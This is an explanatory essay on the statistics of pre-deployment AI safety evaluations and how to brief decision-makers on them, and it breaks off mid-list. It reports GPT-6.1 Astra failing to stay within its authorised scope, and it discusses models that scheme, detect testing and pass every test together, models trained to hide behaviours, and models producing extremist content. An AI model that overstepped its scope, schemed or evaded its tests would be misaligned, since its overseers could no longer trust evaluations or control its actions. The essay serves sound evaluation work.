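# How reliable pre-deployment AI safety evaluations are, and how to tell decision-makers

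## What pre-deployment safety evaluations are and who acts on them

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test of an AI model before its release, to find out what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop users from getting dangerous help and to stop the model from acting outside its permitted limits. Developers test their own models, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of this work concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) and severe harms, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control.

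Many developers write down in advance which results would change their plans, in a company-wide policy called a safety framework. It names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and lists the protections that a model above the threshold needs. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, counted 16 companies that had promised to publish such a framework before an international summit in 2025, and four that had already done so. A model passes a test if its result is on the side of the threshold that permits release. How a model must perform to pass depends on the kind of test.

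### What the tests measure, and what counts as a pass

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to make it succeed. In cybersecurity, a common format is the Capture the Flag challenge, in which the evaluator hides a "flag" in a target computer system, gives the model software tools, and records whether it finds the flag. The results are then compared with a threshold, and a model passes if it performs too weakly to reach it. In OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the highest cyber threshold is "Critical". A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI could still release the model, but only with stronger safeguards, so the decision depended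 more on whether the safeguards work.

Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it is able to act well or badly. A model passes if its rate of misconduct over a chosen set of situations is low enough. In a recent case, Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", relayed that GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists Astra among the models that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. "Reliably" does not specify an acceptable rate, so somebody has to decide whether one breach in a hundred tasks is too many, or one in a hundred thousand.

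Safeguard evaluations measure whether a model's protections hold when people ask for things they should not get. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from a public test of hazardous chemistry knowledge as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often four models complied. They also asked the same models the original, harmless-looking questions as a stand-in for a capability evaluation. For illustration, they set cut-offs of 60% correct answers and 20% compliance, which they call arbitrary.

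| Model | Correct answers (cut-off 60%) | Compliance with dangerous requests (cut-off 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

The models are long out of date, but the comparison shows why a reader needs both columns. o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with few. Gemini 1.5 Pro's compliance was similar to o1's, but an attacker who broke through the safeguards would get much more from o1. Bowen and colleagues found that most companies at the time reported only one of the two measures.

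The word "pass" can mislead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says that "passing" certain capability evaluations does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. "Passing" there seems to mean that the model succeeded at the dangerous task, which is the opposite of the sense used above. A board member who reads "the model passed" should find out which sense the writer meant.

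### How a result travels, and what drops out on the way

The raw score counts flags found, requests refused or answers a grader accepted. Its meaning depends on how hard the evaluators tried. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of effort. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and give low confidence that they have found the most the model can do. The heaviest tier uses full teams of domain experts and can take several weeks. Evaluators can also raise a model's score with better prompts, extra training or added software, and the Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come near what a determined attacker might achieve. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of such attempts as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use.

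The evaluation team then turns scores into a verdict, such as "below the threshold". This verdict can easily leave out the number of attempts, the effort behind them, the distance to the threshold and how unevenly the tests covered different areas. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about the others. The phrase "low cyber capability" leaves out this variation. The verdict also depends on judgement. OpenAI says it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by weighing all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were. It has also treated models as above a threshold only because it could not rule that out. "Above the threshold" may therefore mean that testers saw the capability or that they could not rule it out, and someone who gets only the verdict cannot tell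 which.

The next step is a document for people outside the team. A system card (Google's term is model card) is the developer's public account of a model and its test results at launch. A safety case is more demanding because it must also explain why the results are enough. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It has four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The developer produces the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers receive it. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives much the same definition and traces the practice to older safety-critical industries.

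AI developers have only partly adopted safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, meaning it carries out chains of actions by itself. That rule covers research inside the company, so we can learn little from it about how public releases are approved.

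Even a full safety case may be reported in a single line. Google DeepMind wrote one to support the claim that its models could not scheme, meaning work covertly against their developers. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company cited the case and stated that the model had not reached an alert threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers who compared the company's documents could not tell whether the case had informed the release decision or was only research.

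Outside assessors' reports can also lose information before they reach the public. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The public might therefore get a conclusion without the evidence for it, though Apollo may explain how the removal limits what readers can check.

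At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides how to act on the results, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group can recommend approval, or ask for more tests or stronger protections. How much power the committee has is less clear from outside. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over releases. These details may change, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was in preparation.

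Companies often have clearer rules for reporting bad evaluation results to senior decision-makers than for reporting good ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's rule that the evaluation team reports any result above a critical threshold to senior leadership, which also reviews the report on safeguards before a go/no-go decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Google DeepMind's policy that governance bodies review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Neither rule includes a similar step for a result just below the threshold. Amazon reviews all results in its launch process, so a near miss may still come up, but its senior leaders could easily hear only that the model passed.

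For models that fall under European and Californian law, OpenAI also writes a model report for regulators on its risk assessment and safeguards. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the European side. The company also records why it finds the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, which a bare verdict leaves out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European rules specifically require developers to give their reasons for going ahead.

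### Two questions that a pass leaves side by side

Someone with the logs from a completed test can check whether the model met the threshold. The effects of releasing the model have to be forecast, and they depend on who uses it, how many of those users mean harm, what tools they add and how long the model stays available.

In the chemistry example, a model that complies with 15% of dangerous requests passes because the cut-off is 20%. Whether anyone comes to harm depends on how many people ask, how often they try again and whether they can use the answers, and the test measured none of these. The AI Security Institute wrote that evaluators cannot translate results into assessments of risk without risk modelling, which traces the path from a measured capability to actual harm. The Institute also wrote, before February 2025, that the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify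 a model as safe, and OpenAI's remarks on safety cases in September 2026 suggest that the difficulty remains. Buhl and colleagues say the developer has to show that it followed its framework and also argue that a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

A deployment outcome is what the model does, or what people do with it, after release, in a stated use and over a stated period. A forecast of "the probability of harm" can be right or wrong only if it specifies the event, the period and the use.

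Even one company can define "severe harm" in different ways. OpenAI's legal framework counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its Preparedness Framework requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 200 people and did little other damage would meet only the first definition, so the same release would have a different probability of "severe harm" under each.

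The period a probability covers matters as much. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing some defined event in its first year. If the rate stayed constant, the chance would be about 0.3% in the first month and about 11.5% over three years. Readers of a briefing that gives "4%" without a period have to guess what time span it covers.

The same model poses different risks when it runs behind a monitored service than when anyone can download it, because the owner of a downloaded copy can strip out its safeguards. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues shows what a complete statement looks like. Its objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. It assumes that anyone with a free account can reach the model online and that an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement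 in prompting and added software, and for a set amount of extra training, after which the developer must prepare a new case. The figures are illustrative, but a reader would know what the probability refers to and when to stop relying on it.

### Missed dangers and false reassurance

A missed danger is a model that passes its evaluations and then causes the bad outcome. False reassurance occurs when a pass lowers perceived risk more than the test's reliability warrants. People often confuse the two because both are discovered when a model that passed does harm, but either can occur without the other.

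An evaluation can miss a danger even when nobody misunderstands its result. In an invented example, a company's leaders put the chance of a defined bad outcome in the first year at 10% before the evaluation. The model passes, and the test is good enough to justify lowering the figure to 4%, which is the residual risk after a pass. About four in a hundred releases like this one would still go wrong. If theirs is one of the four, leaders who heard "4%", believed it, and prepared for it have had bad luck.

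Now suppose the leaders hear "passed" and lower their estimate of the risk from 10% to zero, when the evidence supported lowering it only to 4%. The extra four percentage points are false reassurance from the moment of the briefing, whether or not the release goes well. The 96 releases in 100 that do go well add to the problem, because each one looks like proof that the risk was zero. False reassurance can also start with the evaluators. If they report a 4% risk when their test supports lowering the estimate only to 8%, leaders who repeat the figure accurately are still falsely reassured.

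Missed dangers and false reassurance also need different remedies. Better tests reduce missed dangers, but they do little for an executive who takes every pass to mean zero risk, and may even make that reading more tempting. Incident records can reveal missed dangers, but detecting false reassurance requires knowing what people believed before and after the result, and what the test justified them in believing.

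Safety engineers disagreed about the value of safety cases before AI developers adopted them. Buhl and colleagues note that critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review well. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Their opinion is some evidence, but it cannot settle whether the assurance is false, because falsely reassured practitioners would be just as confident.

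## From a test result to the probability of a bad outcome

Leaders can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how far a pass should lower a risk estimate, for example from 10% to 4%. The rule takes three inputs. The base rate is the share of comparable releases that lead to the bad outcome, whatever their test results. Sensitivity is how often the evaluation flags a model whose release would lead to that outcome. Specificity is how often it passes a model whose release would not. The terms come from medicine, where a "positive" test signals a problem, so a model that passes is like a patient who tests negative.

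The output is the residual risk after a pass, which is the probability of the bad outcome given that the model passed. Safety engineers also use "residual risk" for the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the term in that sense and has evaluators record the risk as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, "never silently zero". It would be good to apply the same rule to the residual risk after a pass.

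### One thousand releases

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 comparable releases would go badly. The evaluation flags 70 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 70%. It also flags 90 of the 900 that would go well and passes the other 810, so its specificity is 90%.

| | Would go badly | Would go well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Passed | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

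Of the 840 models that pass, 30 go badly, so the residual risk after a pass is 30/840, or 3.6%. Counts like these are called natural frequencies, and many people find them easier to follow than percentages.

A board considering a model that passed the test needs to know how often such models go well. Of the 840 that passed, 810 go well, or 96.4%. A common mistake is to put this figure at 70% because the test catches 70% of bad models, but that 70% describes only the 100 bad releases. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, writes that most clinicians make the same kind of mistake with medical tests. They use sensitivity, which is the probability of the result given disease, when they want the probability of disease given the result.

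In this example the mistake makes people too pessimistic, but it can also make them much too optimistic. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 releases would go badly and the test is as good as before. Then 240 bad models and 180 good ones pass, so only 43% of the models that pass are safe, but someone who misreads the sensitivity would still think 70% are.

Even the correct figure, that 96.4% of passed models are safe, can make the test look better than it is, because 90% of the releases would have gone well without any test. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In a group where half the people have the condition, a negative result is right 89% of the time. In a group where only 5% have it, a negative result from the same test is right 99% of the time, because 95% of the group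 were healthy to begin with. A developer could likewise report that nearly all the models it passed were safe, mainly because few models were dangerous.

More than half of the alarms are also false, which a reader couldn't infer from the sensitivity alone. Of the 160 flagged models, 70 would go badly and 90 would not. A company that investigates a few alarms and finds nothing may start to discount the rest.

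To turn the table into a formula, write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *c* for the specificity. The share of all releases that are bad and pass is *b*(1 − *s*). The share that are good and pass is (1 − *b*)*c*. The residual risk is the bad passes divided by all passes:

residual risk = *b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*c*]

With the numbers above, that is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.81), which gives 3.6% again.

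### The same calculation in odds

Odds compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it does not. Before the test, 100 releases would go badly for every 900 that would go well, so the odds of a bad outcome are 1:9.

The likelihood ratio of a result states how much more probable that result is if the model is bad than if it is good. Bad models pass 30% of the time and good ones 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.3/0.9, or one third. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* gives the general expression as (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

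1:9 × 1/3 = 1:27

Odds of 1:27 mean one bad release in 28, or 3.6%.

Odds are useful because they separate the evidence from what people believed beforehand. Suppose one board member initially puts the probability of a bad outcome at 10% and another puts it at 30%. They can agree that a pass divides the odds by three, which lowers their estimates to 3.6% and 12.5%. Their remaining disagreement is about the base rate, so discussing the test result further won't resolve it.

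The likelihood ratio also shows why sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypothetical red-teaming campaigns, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. Both have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning they succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but one also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models and the other against 85%. If the first campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value, compared with two thirds if the second campaign fails. Kaur's rates imply that a 10% starting risk would fall to 1.2% in the first case and 6.9% in the second.

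### Five passes in a row

Companies usually run many tests, and a briefing may list several passes one after another. Suppose a model passes five evaluations, each as good as the one above. If the misses are independent, a bad model that slipped past one test is no more likely than any other bad model to slip past the next. The same has to hold for false alarms on good models. Each pass then multiplies the odds by one third:

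1:9 × (1/3)⁵ = 1:2,187

A release that passes all five tests has about a 0.05% chance of being bad. Out of 100 bad releases and 900 good ones, 100 × 0.3⁵ = 0.24 bad ones and 900 × 0.9⁵ = 531 good ones would pass all five.

Now suppose that one bad model in ten passes all five tests for a shared reason. Perhaps these models detect that they are being tested, or all five tests leave out the same kind of attack. Ten of the 100 bad models then pass everything. Of the other 90, 90 × 0.3⁵ = 0.22 pass by chance. About 542 models pass all five tests, and 10.2 of them are bad, so the residual risk is 1.9%, about forty times what it would be if the tests missed bad models independently.

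The result is still 1.9% if each test's overall sensitivity stays at 70%. The blind spot alone would lower sensitivity to 63%, which may make the comparison look unfair, so this calculation makes every test a little better at catching the other 90 models.

| Tests passed | Risk if misses are independent | Risk if one bad model in ten passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
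| 3 | 0.41% | 1.86% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 1.78% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 1.89% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 3.1% |

In the right-hand column, the risk falls until the fourth pass and then starts to rise, because a long run of passes is some evidence that the model is in the blind spot. A good model has a 10% chance of a false alarm on every test, so only about a third of good models pass ten tests in a row, while a bad model in the blind spot passes every time.

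Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out this effect for other kinds of evidence. In one of their examples, witnesses pick a suspect out of a police line-up, and 1% of line-ups have a flaw that leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start out even, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand has this flaw, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three.

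The rise depends on false alarms being independent. If the same 810 good models pass every test, the risk is about 1.2% after five tests and stays near that level however many more the company adds. Either way, further tests with the same blind spot can't detect the ten bad models in it.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for training safe models. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincide. They reviewed seven such methods and tentatively concluded that many fail in the same ways, especially those that take few resources to adopt. They didn't analyze safety evaluations, so their finding gives a reason to look for shared failures there but doesn't show how common they are.

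Evidence from software suggests that failures are independent less often than they seem to be. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

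This matters for safety evaluations because AI models often grade the answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than by chance. Five test suites with different graders may therefore all miss the same harmful answer.

A model that notices it is being tested could make the test results even more dependent on one another. Kaur argues that if such a model settles on one strategy for all its tests, the results together can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does. Five passes could then be little better evidence of safety than one. A decision-maker who sees several passes should therefore find out what could make an unsafe model pass every test, and whether any of the tests would catch it.

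### Where the base rate could come from

Risk modellers usually start from past frequencies. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm occurs without AI, using historical rates, incident reports and case studies. Experts review these estimates before the paper estimates how much AI adds. There is no "without AI" rate to start from when the harm is a model escaping its developer's control.

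The quality of the data also depends on the type of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks with biological attacks. For cyberattacks, modellers can correct wrong estimates using databases of software flaws, reports of breaches and trials on real systems. The modern base rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, so modellers rely on expert judgements that they can't check against outcomes.

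Even with good records, someone has to decide which past releases are comparable. This is the reference-class problem. Every release belongs to many classes, such as releases by one company, releases of models with similar skills, or releases to the general public. Each class may have a different base rate.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose developers have released 200 models, of which four went badly, a rate of 2%. Twenty of the 200 were the most capable models yet when they came out, and three of those went badly, a rate of 15%. A new model, the most capable yet, passes the evaluation described above. Its residual risk is 0.7% if all 200 releases are the right comparison and 5.6% if only the 20 are.

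Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class to use. The smaller class is more like the new model but provides less evidence. With three bad outcomes in 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 38%, so the residual risk could be from about 1% to 17%. A narrower class, such as models above a critical threshold, may contain no past releases. An honest briefing would give the result for more than one plausible class and explain the choice.

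Doctors face the same question with better data. Habibzadeh gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 93%. He assumes that before the test, an 80-year-old man with symptoms has an 80% chance of cancer and a 25-year-old man has a 0.5% chance. If both men test negative, the older man's chance of cancer works out to 55% and the younger man's to about 0.15%. Doctors know that age matters and have seen many patients of both ages. AI developers have few releases to learn from, and they still disagree about which features of a model matter in the way that age does here.

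A base rate taken from past releases may already reflect test results, because most of those models were released only after passing some evaluation. If 2% of them went badly, that 2% may be the risk that remains after a pass, and adjusting it by the likelihood ratio of a similar test would count the same evidence twice. Estimating the base rate before testing would require knowing what the models that failed would have done if released unchanged, but companies hold those models back or add safeguards to them.

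### How often the test would catch a bad model

Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because few evaluators have known bad models to try their tests on. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how the chance of detection depends on where testers put their effort. It covers only dangerous capabilities, which are one step on the way to a bad outcome.

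The model places danger on a single scale and assumes that each test looks for a particular level on it. The detection rate *r*(*y*) describes how well the tests cover level *y*. Evaluators report the highest level at which a test detects danger, *ŷ*, as their estimate of the true level, *y*ₜ. The probability that they report *ŷ* or anything lower is

F(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ

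The integral adds up the coverage between the reported level and the true level, and the exponential gives the probability that this coverage finds nothing. A large gap between the two levels becomes less likely as coverage improves.

The highest danger detected tends to understate the true level because tests can miss dangers near the top, and the model assumes they never detect a danger that isn't there. The reported level can therefore only match the true one or fall below it. If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the average shortfall settles at about 1/*k*. Bova and colleagues define the bias as the average estimate minus the true level and call it positive, but by that definition it can only be zero or negative. Real tests do give false alarms, which could raise the estimate, but Bova and colleagues leave these out to keep the mathematics manageable.

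The illustrations use a danger scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. They compare two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce the published figures. As AI systems improve from the threshold to the top of the scale, the weaker programme has just under a 10% chance of never detecting that they crossed it. If both programmes' detection rates drop to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40% for the weaker programme and about 10% for the stronger one. If the threshold itself lies in the range where the rate is 0.1, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

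Those figures cover the whole rise to the top of the scale, but a release decision concerns one model. The same rates imply that the weaker programme would pass a model at level 6, one unit above the threshold, 61% of the time and the stronger one 14%, so their sensitivities to this model are 39% and 86%. Tests are least sensitive to models just above the threshold, which are also the ones a company is most likely to be arguing about.

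Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out detection rates, meaning the share of dangerous models that a test would catch, from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Apollo reported how often models' responses showed scheming, and METR reported how many tasks a model completed. Neither figure is a detection rate. Most published results have this limitation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or only on pass-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Knowing that a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, for example, isn't enough to work out the test's detection rate.

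Evaluators can measure sensitivity directly with a positive control, which means running the test on a model known to have the dangerous capability and recording how often the test detects it. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. She adds that this rate understates the risk of missing the capability if the real model behaves differently when it notices a test and the control model does not. How often the test flags acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that those models are acceptable.

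*AuditBench* (2026) measured how well an AI investigator with various tools could find hidden behaviours. It used 56 models as positive controls, each trained to have one of 14 such behaviours. How well the tools worked varied greatly with how the models had been trained to adopt the behaviour and conceal it. A test may therefore be much less sensitive to one kind of bad model than to another, and its sensitivity may change again with the next generation of models. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident.

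The next table shows how much these uncertainties matter. The inputs are invented and the specificity is 90% throughout.

| Base rate | Risk after a pass, sensitivity 50% | Risk after a pass, sensitivity 70% | Risk after a pass, sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 19.2% | 12.5% | 4.5% |

The highest figure is about 170 times the lowest, and every cell describes a model that passed. If a company can't narrow down its base rate or its sensitivity, a single number such as 3.6% is more precise than the evidence allows. The calculation is still useful because the company has to state both assumptions, and others can see which one affects the result more.

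### How much evidence a very low risk requires

Some AI safety researchers hope that companies will write high-assurance safety cases showing that the chance of an existential catastrophe from very powerful systems is tiny. One proposed limit is 0.25% over a company's lifetime. One sceptical argument is that companies are unlikely to meet that limit if systems that outperform top human experts at almost all mental work arrive within four years.

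The argument is mainly about scheming. Under its assumptions, there is around a 15% chance that the model's design, its behaviour in tests and experiments on deliberately misaligned models will all point towards safety. If they do, the estimated probability of scheming falls to about 3%. To reduce it to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence or protections worth a likelihood ratio of about 13:1 in favour of safety.

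The arithmetic is correct. A probability of 3% is odds of 3:97, and 0.25% is odds of 0.25:99.75. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 12.3, so 13:1 is slightly more than necessary and brings the risk to 0.24%.

But the company could meet the requirement in two ways. It could find more evidence that the model isn't scheming, which would lower the 3%. Or it could show that its controls would stop a scheming model from causing a catastrophe. The probability of scheming would then stay at 3%, and the controls would have to hold in at least 11 cases out of 12, because 3% × 1/12 = 0.25%. The two requirements are almost equal only because the probabilities are small. The argument's proponent guesses there is a 40% chance that controls can't reduce the risk even tenfold without becoming too burdensome.

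The figure of 13:1 also rests on two simplifications, one that could make it too high and one that could make it too low. The first is that every scheming model causes a catastrophe unless something stops it. If only half of them would, the risk before controls is 1.5% and a sixfold reduction is enough. The second is that scheming can account for the entire 0.25% allowance, although the safety case would also have to cover theft of the model and insiders who use it to seize power. If scheming may account for only half of the allowance, the required likelihood ratio doubles to about 25:1.

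The starting point makes more difference than either. Someone who puts the chance of scheming at 20% before seeing any evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 100:1 to reduce it to 0.25%. The favourable evidence in the argument would supply about 8:1, so further evidence would have to supply the remaining 12.3:1. Someone who puts the chance at 1% after seeing the same favourable evidence needs only another 4:1. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree about every test and still disagree about whether the safety case succeeds. A failed case does not mean that disaster is likely, because a system may have an 80% chance of being safe even if nobody can gather the evidence to show that it is.

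In the 1,000-release example, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3:1, meaning that a good model is three times as likely to pass as a bad one. If the tests were independent, three passes would give 27:1, well above the 12.3:1 the company needs. Because the tests share a blind spot, the ratio peaks at about 6:1, after four passes. Even if the tests never raised a false alarm, the ratio could not exceed 10:1, because one bad model in ten would still pass them all. To reach 12.3:1, the company would need a different kind of evidence that catches some of the models in the blind spot.

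## What a test with no observed failures rules out

In many safety evaluations, evaluators collect a model's replies and count the failures, meaning replies that show the unwanted behaviour. If they find none, the test only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how many replies they collected. Leaders can easily misread a count of zero as a failure rate of zero.

Suppose a model fails on each reply with probability *p*, independently of its other replies. The chance that *n* replies contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. For the upper limit, take the value of *p* at which a clean test has only a 5% chance of happening:

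(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

A test with no failures in 100,000 replies therefore still allows a failure rate of up to 0.003%. If the model gives 10 million replies a day (an invented figure), that is up to 300 failures a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) says that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion replies a day, the same test result would allow up to 30,000 failures a day.

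| Replies tested, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million replies | Chance that a test of this size shows a one-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 95% |

The true failure rate may be far below this upper bound. The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate of 0.003% would produce a test with no observed failures one time in twenty. To calculate the probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.003%, evaluators would also need a prior, just as they need a base rate to calculate the risk after a pass.

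One failure in 100,000 replies raises the upper bound less than people might expect, from 0.003% to about 0.0047%, or from 300 failures a day to about 470. A board that treats zero failures as safe and one as alarming is reacting to a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Evaluators who want a best estimate instead of a ceiling can add half a failure to the count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, does this when comparing forecast rates with observed ones. Zero failures in 100,000 replies then becomes an estimated rate of 0.0005%, or 50 failures a day at the invented volume. A briefing could give both the ceiling and the best estimate, so that readers don't mistake the ceiling for a prediction.

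### Where the bound breaks

The rule of three holds only if the test replies resemble those in real use, fail independently of one another, and are graded correctly.

If the test leaves out some kinds of use, the bound doesn't cover them. Suppose 1% of real requests resemble no test prompt. The model could fail on all of them and still pass the test, so its overall failure rate could be about 1%, more than 300 times the bound of 0.003%.

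GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 0% for extremist content on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation, which uses production prompts that earlier made models misbehave. But Williams and colleagues found such content in production, at rates of 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies respectively. The last rate would mean 460 cases a day at 10 million daily replies. The test's size alone could explain the zeros, because even a few hundred prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

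Independence fails when evaluators collect many replies to the same prompt. Suppose the 100,000 replies include 100 to each of 1,000 prompts. If a prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the evaluators have run only 1,000 real trials, and the upper bound is 0.3%, a hundred times higher. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence, but the prompt matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues had an AI model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases were not meant to trick the models that would receive them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had an estimated 0.02% chance of replying harmfully to the original wording and a 45% chance of doing so for the worst paraphrase.

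Grading errors also raise the bound. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 100,000 graded replies give the same bound as 80,000 graded perfectly, which is 0.00375%. If it catches 10%, the bound is 0.03%. If it always misses one type of failure, such as a lie that looks like an honest answer, a test with no observed failures sets no limit on how often that type occurs, no matter how many replies the evaluators collect.

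### How common a new misbehaviour could be without anyone noticing

A grader looks for known types of misbehaviour, but a new model may misbehave in ways that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues calculated how common an unlisted type would have to be for their audit to be very likely to find it. For this calculation they used about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, which they sampled in March 2026 after its release. Their main method, deployment simulation, instead has the unreleased model write the next reply in past real conversations.

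They predicted in advance that no new type of misbehaviour would occur at or above a threshold, which they derived in four steps:

1. They assumed that the audit finds every new type that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
2. They assumed that there are at most 10 new types.
3. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any type at or above the threshold. Split across 10 types, that leaves 0.5% for each.
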